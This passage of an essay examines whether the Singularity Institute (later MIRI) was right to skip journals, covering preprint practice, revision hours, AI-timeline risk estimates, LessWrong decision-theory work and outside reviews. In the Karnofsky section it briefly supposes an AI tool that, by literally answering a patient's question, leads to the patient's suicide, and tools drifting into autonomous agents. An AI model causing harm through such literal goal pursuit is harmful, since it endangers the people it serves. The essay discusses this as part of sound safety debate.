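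His evidence that papers reached busy readers was thin. He named two people, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had come to existential risk through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", and said he did not yet have permission to share the rest of his evidence. Vance doubted that people who dismissed the Institute for lacking peer-reviewed papers would take it seriously once it had some. Another commenter said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the field, partly because they had passed peer review but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained. A preprint can have those qualities too, so the commenter's experience is better evidence for careful writing than for journals.

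### How academics got round the delay

Several people in the thread said that academics did not wait for journals either. One said that, in his experience, researchers usually talk an idea over with colleagues, write a draft, and post it on a personal website when they submit it to a journal, so they hear from both reviewers and readers. Another said that scholars used preprint servers and discussion lists for debate, and that formal publication settled which version of a paper people should argue about.

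An experimental psychologist agreed with Vance that the lag was huge. Researchers in that field shared ideas with other laboratories mainly through conference talks and posters, and academics had been slow to use the web for formal discussion. So people who went to the conferences heard about new work early, but others might well have to wait for the journal.

Commenters on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* had discussed an extreme case from mathematics a year earlier. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of spaces, on arXiv in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians could start checking it immediately. But the Clay Mathematics Institute did not offer him its prize until 2010, because its rules require a peer-reviewed solution to stand unchallenged for some years. A mathematician in the same discussion said colleagues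 were also slightly more likely to look at a preprint if a major journal had accepted it.

Yudkowsky treated journal articles differently from other texts. In 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to a draft chapter that criticised his ideas about AI. Yudkowsky explained that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but he had singled out Hibbard because the remark he quoted had appeared in a peer-reviewed AI journal. He had read Hibbard's book online, then searched the journal articles for a quotation making the same point.

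Once a preprint is online, a slow journal delays only readers who care whether the paper has passed peer review. That delay is a poor reason not to submit, because without a submission those readers would never get a peer-reviewed version.

### What publishers allowed

Posting a preprint was safe only if the publisher did not object. Mathematics and physics journals had accepted papers from arXiv for years, while many medical and chemistry journals refused work that had already appeared online. The Institute's subjects were closer to mathematics and physics. In the comments under *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, a reader who had lost access to journals after leaving university asked how outsiders would read the papers. Someone replied that the Institute could put them on its own website, "assuming permission from the journal".

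Two large publishers evidently let the Institute's authors share drafts of book chapters before publication. Yudkowsky was circulating drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* by June 2006, one of them on the Institute's website, and Oxford University Press published the book two years later. Hibbard was responding to one of these drafts when he raised his objections, so outside criticism did not have to wait for the book.

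Springer was similarly permissive about preprints of chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*. In the post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for comments on a chapter he had written with Louie Helm. By 31 March 2012, about a year before the book came out, the post linked to a preprint. A free copy on the Institute's website, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), has a note saying it contains "minor changes".

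Journals seem to have been no stricter, at least with the Institute. In June 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that all its publications were free on its website, and that the same was true of all Bostrom's papers. He did not say whether every publisher had given permission. But authors could check a journal's rules before submitting, and would have had reason to choose another if it refused permission.

For years, researchers at Bostrom's Oxford institute had submitted papers to journals and also posted them on their own websites, where, according to Muehlhauser, far more people read them. In April 2011 a LessWrong reader proposed that the Oxford institute publish in journals and the Singularity Institute not do so. The proposal makes more sense as a way to save work than as a way to publish sooner, since both organisations could post their papers immediately. The Oxford researchers needed journal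 articles for their careers, so they gained more from each hour of revision than somebody at the Singularity Institute did.

### How many hours a journal paper took

Preprints do not remove the author's extra work. The participants put very different figures on it, none of which came from a systematic count.

In December 2011, Muehlhauser complained of three sets of "dozens" of hours per paper, which add up to at least 72 hours if each "dozens" means at least 24. He sounded less worried in the 2012 debate. He wrote that correspondence and revision with a badly run journal might take an author "a few hours" before the author moved on to another. If a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that the Institute did not think improved the paper, the Institute would not publish there.

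A few hours earlier, a graduate student had told Vance about a much worse case, a paper that took hundreds of hours of work over a full year to get published. She asked why academics put up with this if they could go to another journal. Muehlhauser answered that their careers depended on satisfying their advisers or getting into particular journals, and that his own researchers' careers did not.

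Stanford Medicine's *Publish or perish* (2019) reports that a team studying inefficiency in academic publishing recorded just over 25 hours spent reformatting its own paper before a journal accepted it. This too is only one paper, and the count leaves out any time the team spent answering reviewers.

The Institute averaged six papers a year from 2009 to 2011. The next table shows what each figure would have meant for the Institute if it had put that many through journals. The calculation uses a working year of 2,000 hours and counts "hundreds" as 300.

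| Basis of the figure | Hours per paper | Hours per year | Share of one person's working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's count of its reformatting | 25 | 150 | 8% |
| Muehlhauser's limit on useless revisions | 30 | 180 | 9% |
| Muehlhauser's estimate of work after acceptance | 72 | 432 | 22% |
| The student's paper | 300 | 1,800 | 90% |

At 25 or 30 hours a paper, the Institute would have lost about a month of one person's time each year, a small loss if journals brought in even one good researcher. At 300 hours a paper, the work would have taken almost all of one full-time employee's time. The student's case is probably a poor guide, because an author at the Institute could withdraw a paper from a demanding journal and start again elsewhere. Preprints make this easier, since most readers don't have to wait for a paper that is already online.

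### Whose hours they were

Much of the work that people blamed on journals came from writing carefully. Vance thought organising a blog post well and adding citations would take fairly little effort. Muehlhauser replied that it could take far more than she imagined. Yudkowsky found it very difficult, and his "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" had no citations, although philosophers had been discussing the same questions for centuries. But once somebody had done that work, Muehlhauser saw little reason not to turn the result into a paper, and another commenter agreed. On this view, journals add only the work of formatting and dealing with editors and reviewers.

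In March 2011, Muehlhauser advised authors to submit papers in any standard format and adopt the journal's own style only after acceptance. A commenter warned that busy journals would probably reject a badly formatted paper at the start. Muehlhauser may have had this reformatting in mind when he later said that most of the work came after acceptance.

The time taken from research also depends on who does the work. In March 2011 Muehlhauser suggested that people with good ideas but no patience for the literature find a co-author who enjoyed reading it. By June 2012 remote research assistants were helping him with literature searches. Assistants cost money but took little away from research, whereas nobody else could replace Yudkowsky's time. But assistants could not do everything. Muehlhauser thought that very few people had the training to write in the style philosophers expect.

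The Institute was willing to spend even Yudkowsky's time on rewriting when it valued the readers. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), he was turning his long series of blog posts into two marketable books on rationality that February. Turning a report into a journal article is the same kind of work, since in both cases the author rewrites already public ideas for new readers. His choice reflects the view he stated a month later that philosophers were not his audience.

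Muehlhauser made the same sort of calculation about the website. When a reader complained that PDFs put him off almost as much as a paywall, Muehlhauser replied that he had asked his typesetters what it would cost to produce the papers as web pages, and had decided it wasn't worth the money until the Institute had more funding.

With preprints available, the argument for skipping journals is about how a small staff should spend its time. Whether a journal takes four months or two years no longer matters, and the arrival date of advanced AI matters less, because wasted hours are a loss on any timeline. An early date still matters somewhat, since a reputation built through journals may take years to attract researchers. The argument also no longer applies equally to every paper. Concern about delay would rule out slow journals altogether, but a group short of time can post everything and submit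 only the papers that need little extra work or that particular academics ought to read.

Researchers could share results before publication, but they still had to find time to write the journal article, as Christiano's work at MIRI shows. At a workshop in November 2012, he helped develop a way for a logical system to assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), in October 2013 he had just presented the latest version in a talk at Harvard and was still writing it up for a journal.

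## What the months saved were worth

Releasing a result a year early matters only if somebody uses it during that year and the work that follows is needed before some deadline. If AI arrives in 2060 and researchers solve the safety problem in 2050, solving it in 2049 would not make anyone safer. The Singularity Institute's best example of early use was its work on decision theory, which Muehlhauser offered in December 2011 as proof that research could move quickly without journals.

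### Eighteen months and a deadline

Suppose a journal delays a result by 18 months, roughly the average for philosophy plus one rejection, and nobody can read it in the meantime. Suppose also that this result is the last thing researchers need to make AI safe. The delay then does harm only if AI arrives during those 18 months. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of a 15-year window, the chance is 1.5 divided by 15, or 10%. With a 90-year window, it is under 2%.

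These windows roughly match the Institute's forecast in 2001 and the vaguer "this century" that its researchers were using by 2011. Someone who thought both were equally plausible would put the chance at about 6%, and six-sevenths of that would come from the short window. So even people who doubted the early dates had some reason to worry about them.

A 10% chance of disaster would be an excellent reason to avoid journals, but delaying a paper carries that risk only if that one paper decides the outcome. If any given paper has a one in a hundred chance of being decisive, the risk from delaying it falls to one in a thousand, even with the short window.

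Delays matter much more in serial research, where each result builds on the last. If five such results each wait 18 months before anyone else can read them, the delays add up to 7.5 years. Making each result available immediately would avoid this. Five independent results can all wait at the same time, so the total delay is only 18 months.

| Period in which AI is equally likely to arrive | Chance that it arrives in a given 18 months | Chance that it arrives in a given 7.5 years |
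|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10% | 50% |
| 30 years | 5% | 25% |
| 90 years | 1.7% | 8.3% |

Unless researchers exchanged drafts, publication delays could add up over a long chain of papers, each building on the last, and become a serious problem even for someone who expected AI to take most of a century.

### When early work is worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether an hour of work against such risks does more good now or later. He was writing about when to do the work, not where to publish it, but a publication delay does harm only if early work is valuable.

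Ord's main argument for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about time. Somebody might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was more important, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Based on expert surveys, he estimated that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

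Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Ord lists correcting a wrong course, improving one's own abilities and getting more people to work on the problem later. He thought an hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work. He was least sure about serial research, which he compared to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years early at most, and he could not say how many years research would need.

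On Ord's view, the Institute would lose less by delaying a technical result than by delaying a text that recruited people. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20% a year. If growth starts 18 months late, there will be 24% fewer researchers at every later date until growth levels off. This is a large loss, and it does not depend on AI arriving in any particular year.

But recruitment can also be a reason to publish in journals. Ord thought that researchers might need to do some technical work early to make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to take it up. If journal articles would have had that effect, the Institute may have delayed the growth of the field by publishing informally, even though its work reached existing readers sooner.

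### Decision theory on LessWrong

After describing the Polymath Project in his video, Muehlhauser said the Institute had "already done this", though not quite as fast. Yudkowsky had posted open problems in decision theory, and readers had proposed solutions and improved them. A workshop followed, and then a mailing list. Muehlhauser said people on the list were making original progress "quite rapidly", but he gave no dates and named nobody except Yudkowsky.

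The exchange began in the summer of 2009, when 15 LessWrong readers were living and working together in a house in Santa Clara, California, as part of an Institute programme. One of them asked Yudkowsky whether he could hand over any part of the Friendly AI problem for somebody else to solve and perhaps write up. By 20 July, Yudkowsky had replied with a LessWrong post about problems that his timeless decision theory could not handle. He said the answer to the question was almost always no, and that this was "the one exception" he could think of. Muehlhauser's example is therefore weak evidence that blogs would have sped up the rest of the research, because it was the one part that Yudkowsky then considered suitable for outsiders.

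The subject was also unusual in being safe to discuss. A later advertisement for the programme, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, lists decision theory among the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user, invented a version of one of Yudkowsky's problems in which a being that predicts people's choices, and never lies, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being gives you $1 million, but only if it predicts that you would have paid it $1,000 had the coin landed heads. The coin lands heads, and the being asks you for $1,000. Paying seems pointless, because you already know that you won't get the million. But people who would pay gain an average of $499,500 per flip, while people who would refuse gain nothing. Yudkowsky thought paying was right, but he had no general theory that gave this answer.

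Wei Dai's proposal of 13 August, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, solves it. Dai describes a program that chooses what to output when it receives a given input. When the program receives the input "heads", it still takes the possibility of tails into account. It calculates what would happen, in every world its preferences cover, if it responded to "heads" by paying. Paying costs $1,000 in one world and brings in $1 million in the other, where the being predicts the program's response, so the program pays. Dai's approach became known as updateless decision theory.

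Six days later, Yudkowsky outlined his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where he wrote that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of his open problems. He apparently became more confident later. Under *What's the difference between an real artist and a poseur?*, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky tells another user, "you solved one of them".

Other readers helped by pointing to existing research. Yudkowsky had described a puzzle from Robin Hanson in which ten people divide a pie by majority vote. Any six can agree to share it among themselves, but two of the six can always do better by making an offer to the four left out, so no agreement lasts. Readers told him that economists had studied this for years and called it an "empty core", and one recommended a textbook chapter. Yudkowsky learned this sooner from blog readers than he would have from a journal's reviewers,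 but he could also have found it in a library.

### What happened during the months saved

Dai found a flaw in his own theory and posted a correction on 19 February 2010, half a year after first posting the theory. In the first version, the program chose its response to each input separately, which causes trouble when the responses have to fit together. Suppose two copies of a program see different numbers and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. If each copy considers only its own number, both may well choose A. In the corrected version, the program first chooses a complete plan, such as "answer A to 1 and B to 2", and then looks up the answer for its own number.

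Somebody else soon wrote the theory up more formally. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule in mathematical notation and cites two of Dai's posts. For every possible plan *f*, the program calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is the probability of outcome E if the program follows plan *f*, and U(E) is how much the program values that outcome. It then follows the plan with the highest total. At Oxford, Armstrong, in *Anthropic Decision Theory*, worked on a related puzzle about people who don't know which of several identical situations they are in, and cited a LessWrong post in a technical report.

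LessWrong's list of later pages that link to Dai's proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives a rough measure of how soon people used it. The list has 17 posts from before 2015, not counting a notice for a local meeting, and the last of them is MIRI's research guide of November 2014. Ten of the 17 appeared within 14 months of the proposal, before an average philosophy journal would have printed an article submitted the day Dai posted. A link does not prove that the later post needed the earlier one, and Dai wrote at least one of the ten. Still, people were evidently reading and discussing the idea during the months that a journal would have taken.

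If Yudkowsky had sent his problems to a philosophy journal in July 2009 and shown them to nobody else, they would probably have appeared around September 2010. If Dai had replied a month later through another journal, Yudkowsky would have read the solution in about December 2011, the month Muehlhauser recorded his video. The exchange actually took about a month. A preprint would have been almost as quick, though Yudkowsky might have had fewer readers and would have had to write more than a blog post.

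Philosophers working on related problems at the time also shared preprints. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) discusses people who do badly because they cannot commit themselves in advance, which is also the difficulty with the coin. The paper is dated 20 May 2009, two months before Yudkowsky's post, and replies to a paper from 2004. Journals may not have caused all of that five-year gap, since Meacham may have started late.

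The time saved did not help anyone meet a deadline. Decision theory still had open problems in 2014, and no one working on an AI project was waiting for the answers. The early start also did not settle the matter among philosophers. A journal rejected the successor to Yudkowsky's theory, and in 2018 a reviewer explained why in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Faster progress also may not have made people safer. One participant in the discussions, probably Dai, later wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help people build unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. If he was right, publishing sooner hastened both kinds of AI and left safety researchers no further ahead.

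### The Polymath Project

Muehlhauser's model for this kind of work was a project in pure mathematics. Nielsen recounts how it began in *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*. On 1 February 2009, Tim Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him find a new proof of a known theorem. He gave them rules for working together and 38 observations to start from. Six people posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours.

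The density Hales–Jewett theorem is about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The two-digit strings made from 1, 2 and 3 fill a three-by-three grid. Replacing the *x* in "1*x*" with each digit in turn gives 11, 12 and 13, which form a line, and doing the same with "*xx*" gives the diagonal 11, 22 and 33. Longer strings fill a grid with more dimensions. The theorem implies that as the strings get longer, the largest share of them you can choose without completing a line shrinks towards zero. It also holds for larger sets of digits. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved it in 1991 with advanced methods from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof for three digits.

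On 10 March he announced that he was confident the group had found an elementary proof of the full theorem. The group posted 800 comments in 37 days, about 22 a day. Many built on earlier comments, so this is close to the ideal case for the chain calculation.

But the project does not show how much time people save by avoiding journals, because mathematicians don't normally submit half-finished ideas to journals. They discuss them with colleagues in person or by email. Gowers was replacing those private conversations with public ones, and he thought the gain was enormous. He compared ordinary research to pushing a car and the project to driving one. The Institute could have worked this way and still sent the results to a journal.

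The Polymath group published *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2012) in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath. The paper appeared about three years after the proof was announced, but other mathematicians did not have to wait for it. In October 2009, the Mathematical Association of America reported that Tim Austin had already used the group's ideas in another proof (MAA, 2009).

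The paper also seems to have improved before it appeared in print. For three digits, it gives a string length at which any set containing a given share of the strings must contain a line. This length is a tower of powers of two (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). For a share *d*, the tower's height is proportional to 1/*d*³ in the preprint's abstract and 1/*d*² in the journal's. If *d* is one tenth, the height falls from a thousand levels to a hundred, ignoring the constants. The authors may have found this improvement without help from reviewers, but they would have had less reason to keep working on the text if they had stopped at the blog.

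The figure of 27 contributors is less impressive than it sounds. *Polymath* (2009), a mathematician's blog post written days after the announcement, quotes Gowers as saying that the contributors had "settled down to a handful", all of whom he knew personally. They included Terence Tao, who like Gowers had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The blogger suspected that younger mathematicians stayed away because their careers depended on proving results of their own. The Institute's readers faced less of this career risk, but the Institute had nobody comparable to Gowers and Tao to attract them.

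The mathematicians also knew that the theorem was true, and they could agree on whether a proof was correct. In decision theory, people disagree about what a correct answer would look like. Many philosophers would refuse to pay the $1,000 after seeing heads, and quick commenting won't persuade them to accept a theory whose main merit is that it recommends paying.

The method worked again in mathematics. According to ThatsMaths' *Massive Collaboration in Maths* (2019), another 15 formal Polymath projects followed the first. One of them refined Yitang Zhang's method for proving that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are no further apart than some fixed distance, and brought that distance down to 4,680. It then combined his ideas with those of James Maynard and reduced the distance to 246. Again, each improvement depended on earlier work, and everyone could easily compare the numbers.

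### The forecasts and the head start

The Institute forecast in 2001 that AI smarter than people would arrive between 2005 and 2020, but none did. In hindsight, no paper from 2001 or 2009 had to be ready by 2020, and the 10% risk in the first calculation never materialised.

In 2011 nobody knew this. A person who still believed the old forecast would have become more worried, because only nine years of its window were left. If AI was equally likely to arrive in any of those years, the chance that it would arrive in the next 18 months was almost 17%. But by then the Institute's own researchers no longer relied on those dates. Under the estimates they were using, the chance was closer to 2%, as a reasonable person could have worked out at the time. The delay would have been important only if AI was coming soon or if a long series of results each depended on the one before, and Muehlhauser argued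 for neither in his video.

A defender of the Institute can reply that a head start is useful whenever AI arrives, because researchers who begin 18 months sooner and keep up the same pace will be 18 months further along in 2020, 2040 or any other year. On this view, the failed forecast only delays the benefit. Dai's first post gives this reply some support, since MIRI was still directing new researchers to the post in 2014.

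The lasting value of a head start depends on how the field grows. Five people who each gain 18 months gain 7.5 person-years of work. If the field later has 500 researchers, they can do the same amount in less than a week, as long as they can divide it among themselves. Extra people speed up serial research much less, because each step depends on the one before. The reply is therefore strongest for serial research, which is also where Ord was least certain how early people needed to begin.

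Ord added another argument for early work, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If AI comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on its risks, so each extra hour will have made more difference than in a large field. It can therefore make sense to prepare for an early arrival even if a late one is more likely. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down and that people should plan their work together as a portfolio, with some preparing for an early date and others for a late one.

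Cotton-Barratt's argument justifies the Institute's decision to work on AI risk in 2001 much better than its decision to avoid journals. If AI had arrived in 2012, Dai's solution would have been useful because he had found it in 2009 and other people could read it. Submitting a journal article the same week would not have made the solution less useful, as long as the post stayed online and writing the article did not keep Dai from his next idea.

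## What skipping review delayed

The Institute avoided months of waiting by publishing informally, but outside experts might have criticised its work sooner, and some academics might have taken up its ideas earlier, if it had sent papers to journals. These losses are harder to measure than a journal's delay. No similar organisation submitted all its work to journals during the same years, so nobody can say for certain what reviewers would have changed.

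### Karnofsky's objections

People had repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky explained why he did not plan to recommend it to donors. He had read a very large share of its public writing and talked at length with its supporters, which is much more work than a journal reviewer does.

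Karnofsky thought that an AI built to pursue "Friendly" goals would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the Institute's AI was safe, he would still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. This objection also counts against relying on journals, since two or three reviewers can hardly offer more assurance than 100 experts.

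Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. A far more capable AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best achieve a goal and then showing people the answer. He called this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plans. He complained that the Institute had published almost nothing on the distinction and had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

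Finally, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the difference between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. More limited AI tools might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless by the time somebody built a general AI.

Karnofsky also complained that the Institute published little for the size of its staff, had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test itself against objective standards. He admitted that his own case was not tight, but said the Institute's arguments were too vague to refute properly. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the objections were either correct or ones the Institute had not answered "in clear argumentative writing".

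### Would reviewers have objected sooner?

The tool objection was about four years old by then. In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions would need goals to decide how to think. According to Karnofsky, two commenters on the post seemed to have something like a tool in mind. One was Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The discussion did not settle the matter.

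In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell (2011) also put online his 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in which he discussed tools. Yudkowsky did not answer in detail until June 2012. Blog readers had spotted the gap quickly, but nobody could make him fill it. An editor could have refused to publish until he did.

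Reviewers might easily have missed the point, though. Karnofsky's examples of writing that took agents for granted included a survey by Muehlhauser and Salamon, which reviewers had commented on for the academic book *Singularity Hypotheses*, and a journal paper on question-answering AIs by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. In his reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that tools had not been the obvious answer for AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky either. The leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI for three and a half pages without mentioning tools.

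Blog readers also contributed arguments that a philosophy journal's reviewers probably would not have made. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator said that he automates his work by first writing a program that answers a question, then, once it is reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible. If AI developers have the same habit, their tools will soon become agents. Yudkowsky used another reader's example in his reply. In it, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, although the AI only answered the question.

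Clearer papers might have saved time by showing Karnofsky what the Institute believed. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had attributed his disagreement with most of its supporters to the argument that even a tiny chance of success justifies a donation if the stakes are high enough. But Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected that argument. Two years passed between Karnofsky's first public doubts and his full list of objections, and a short, precise paper in 2010 could have shortened that gap. The paper would not have needed to appear in a journal, but reviewers tend to ask for precision.

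The Institute could also have asked for criticism without submitting papers to journals. When Muehlhauser became executive director and phoned its official advisers, most of them told him, "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!" One commenter wondered whether the Institute, if it had ignored standard books on running a non-profit, might also have ignored the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

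### The reviews of 2016

By 2016 MIRI was doing mostly mathematical research, and Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff. Four of the results existed as papers, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers anonymously. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme, and everyone involved at Open Philanthropy then met for a day to compare impressions.

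Four of the five results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who has seen many digits of pi should think a very distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5, even though a long enough calculation would reveal it. Ordinary probability theory does not cover this case because it assumes people know everything that follows from what they believe.

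Reviewers generally found the work non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought expert supervision would have made such a student substantially more productive. The main exception was a paper on programs that reason about their own proofs, which its external reviewer considered technically impressive. It had already appeared in the proceedings of a conference on theorem proving, but one paper is too little evidence to credit the conference's reviewers for its quality.

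Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, so the doubts cost MIRI about $1 million in the first year. In 2017 it renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017).

Better papers might not have removed those doubts, because the advisers also questioned whether the problems mattered. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if people built highly capable AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. This is a problem for the argument from speed, because AI arriving early was the best reason to hurry and also the case in which the advisers expected the research to help least. No reviewer could have raised the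 advisers' objection to the Institute's papers in 2005, when few people expected much from deep learning.

MIRI had heard some of the objections three years earlier. In an October 2013 conversation, published as MIRI (2014), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that developers would have to design an AI for safety from the beginning, and questioned whether mathematicians had the right skills for the work. Dario Amodei, also an AI researcher, was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained components that nobody fully understood. Both men were among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2016. MIRI had therefore found knowledgeable critics without going through a journal, but it had not persuaded them.

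In its response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable but defended the research. Reviewers had dismissed two of the papers as unimportant. One gave a way of assigning probabilities that respects logic, so that the probabilities of two claims known to contradict each other never add up to more than 100%. The other gave a way of learning from patterns. MIRI's researchers found that the simplest versions of the two methods did not work together, and their attempts to combine them led to logical induction, a more general method that MIRI considered its best result. MIRI conceded that if the reviewers had not seen the papers' importance, the explanations might have been weak.

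Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviewers point by point. He had predicted a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would react to the logic paper with indifference and a 20% chance of a bad review. MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they did not have time for a long discussion. If so, the reviews are weaker evidence in either direction. On several of the deepest disagreements, Soares promised to explain MIRI's reasons when he had time to write them up, so critics were still waiting for written explanations years after Muehlhauser had complained of 30 to 40 unwritten papers.

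### What reviewers improved

Muehlhauser had been through review himself by June 2012, as a co-author of two chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*. In his debate with Vance about academic papers, he said that he had acted on the useful feedback and ignored the rest, and that he thought the chapters were "significantly improved". He was judging his own work, though, and a stricter editor might not have let him ignore so much. He thought *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, might reject a paper he had written with Bostrom because it was too philosophical.

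The 2016 reviews also mixed valuable corrections with comments that missed the point. One of the papers, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about a forecaster who may wait a very long time to learn whether each forecast was right. Soares had said beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. A reviewer then found several problems in the proof of the main theorem. In one step, the authors had applied an inequality to a quantity that depended on chance, although the inequality holds only for numbers fixed in advance.

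The reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares accepted that it was "a bit lax", and one of the authors, Jessica Taylor, published clarifications. The paper had gone online in April 2016 and Soares replied in September, so readers had an unclear proof for about five months. If the paper had waited for review at an average mathematics journal, readers probably would not have seen it by then.

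The same reviewer asked why the authors had not used a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better past records. Soares answered that the paper already showed how this method fails. In its example, a single coin toss determines the outcome of a long run of forecasts. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads builds up an excellent record, and the method wrongly gives it more weight. But he admitted that the paper's notation was more unusual than it needed to be, since "we aren't natives to this subfield".

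One participant in the 2012 debate had expected review to help Yudkowsky in this way. The commenter wrote that having to cite other people's work would be "excellent discipline" and would keep Yudkowsky from reinventing ideas. Muehlhauser's research assistants could find relevant papers, but a specialist would know without searching which methods a field already used.

### Readers who waited for Bostrom

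Some people dismissed the Institute's ideas because of how it presented them. In a discussion of whether academic papers are worth writing, one reader recalled thinking Yudkowsky's ideas "glib and crankish" for years because of his style, and taking AI risk seriously only once Bostrom wrote about it. Another participant, who worked in science, said they immediately dismissed claims in any paper without peer review. A commenter on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* paraphrased a speaker at a sceptics' conference who compared all unreviewed work to the ramblings of a notorious internet crank.

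Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. But it blamed MIRI's unusual and undiplomatic manner, not its failure to use journals. Reviewed papers by the same people might therefore have done the same damage, which a more tactful blog might have avoided.

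Muehlhauser thought presentation mattered more than affiliation. In 2012 he asked readers to imagine a busy academic who receives "Creating Friendly AI" from one person and a recent chapter, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", from another. He thought the chapter looked much less like the work of a crank, although none of its authors was at an elite university. He also said that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" had strongly influenced many of the important people working on existential risk.

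Informal work also reached AI developers and, as the Rutgers dissertation shows, academics. In his 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as telling other developers to "listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Muehlhauser credited the Singularity Summit with bringing in the philosopher David Chalmers, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction with attracting mathematicians and computer scientists. Open Philanthropy said informal conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which it later made one of its main areas.

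Formal publication brought more citations, at least for Yudkowsky. A commenter said in April 2011 that each of his chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* already had more Google Scholar citations than his much older web tutorial on Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. The comparison is rough, because researchers have less reason to cite an introduction to a well-known theorem than an original argument.

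Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, had a much larger effect than any of these. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and other well-known figures in science and technology discussed its subject publicly. One essayist, writing soon afterwards, thought it had done more to spread concern about AI than dozens of papers would have. The essayist also noted that researchers cited it only moderately often, and that Bostrom's journal papers had reached fewer readers because their ideas were so unconventional.

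It is unclear how much of the 13 years between "Creating Friendly AI" in 2001 and *Superintelligence* in 2014 the Institute lost by not writing for academics. A university press was clearly not enough by itself, because the same press had published two chapters by Yudkowsky in 2008, and they got nothing like the same response. Bostrom was an Oxford professor and a more careful writer, and he had a whole book to make the case. AI was also improving quickly by 2014, and Google had bought DeepMind that January. Any of these could explain much of the difference, and one book isn't enough to separate them.

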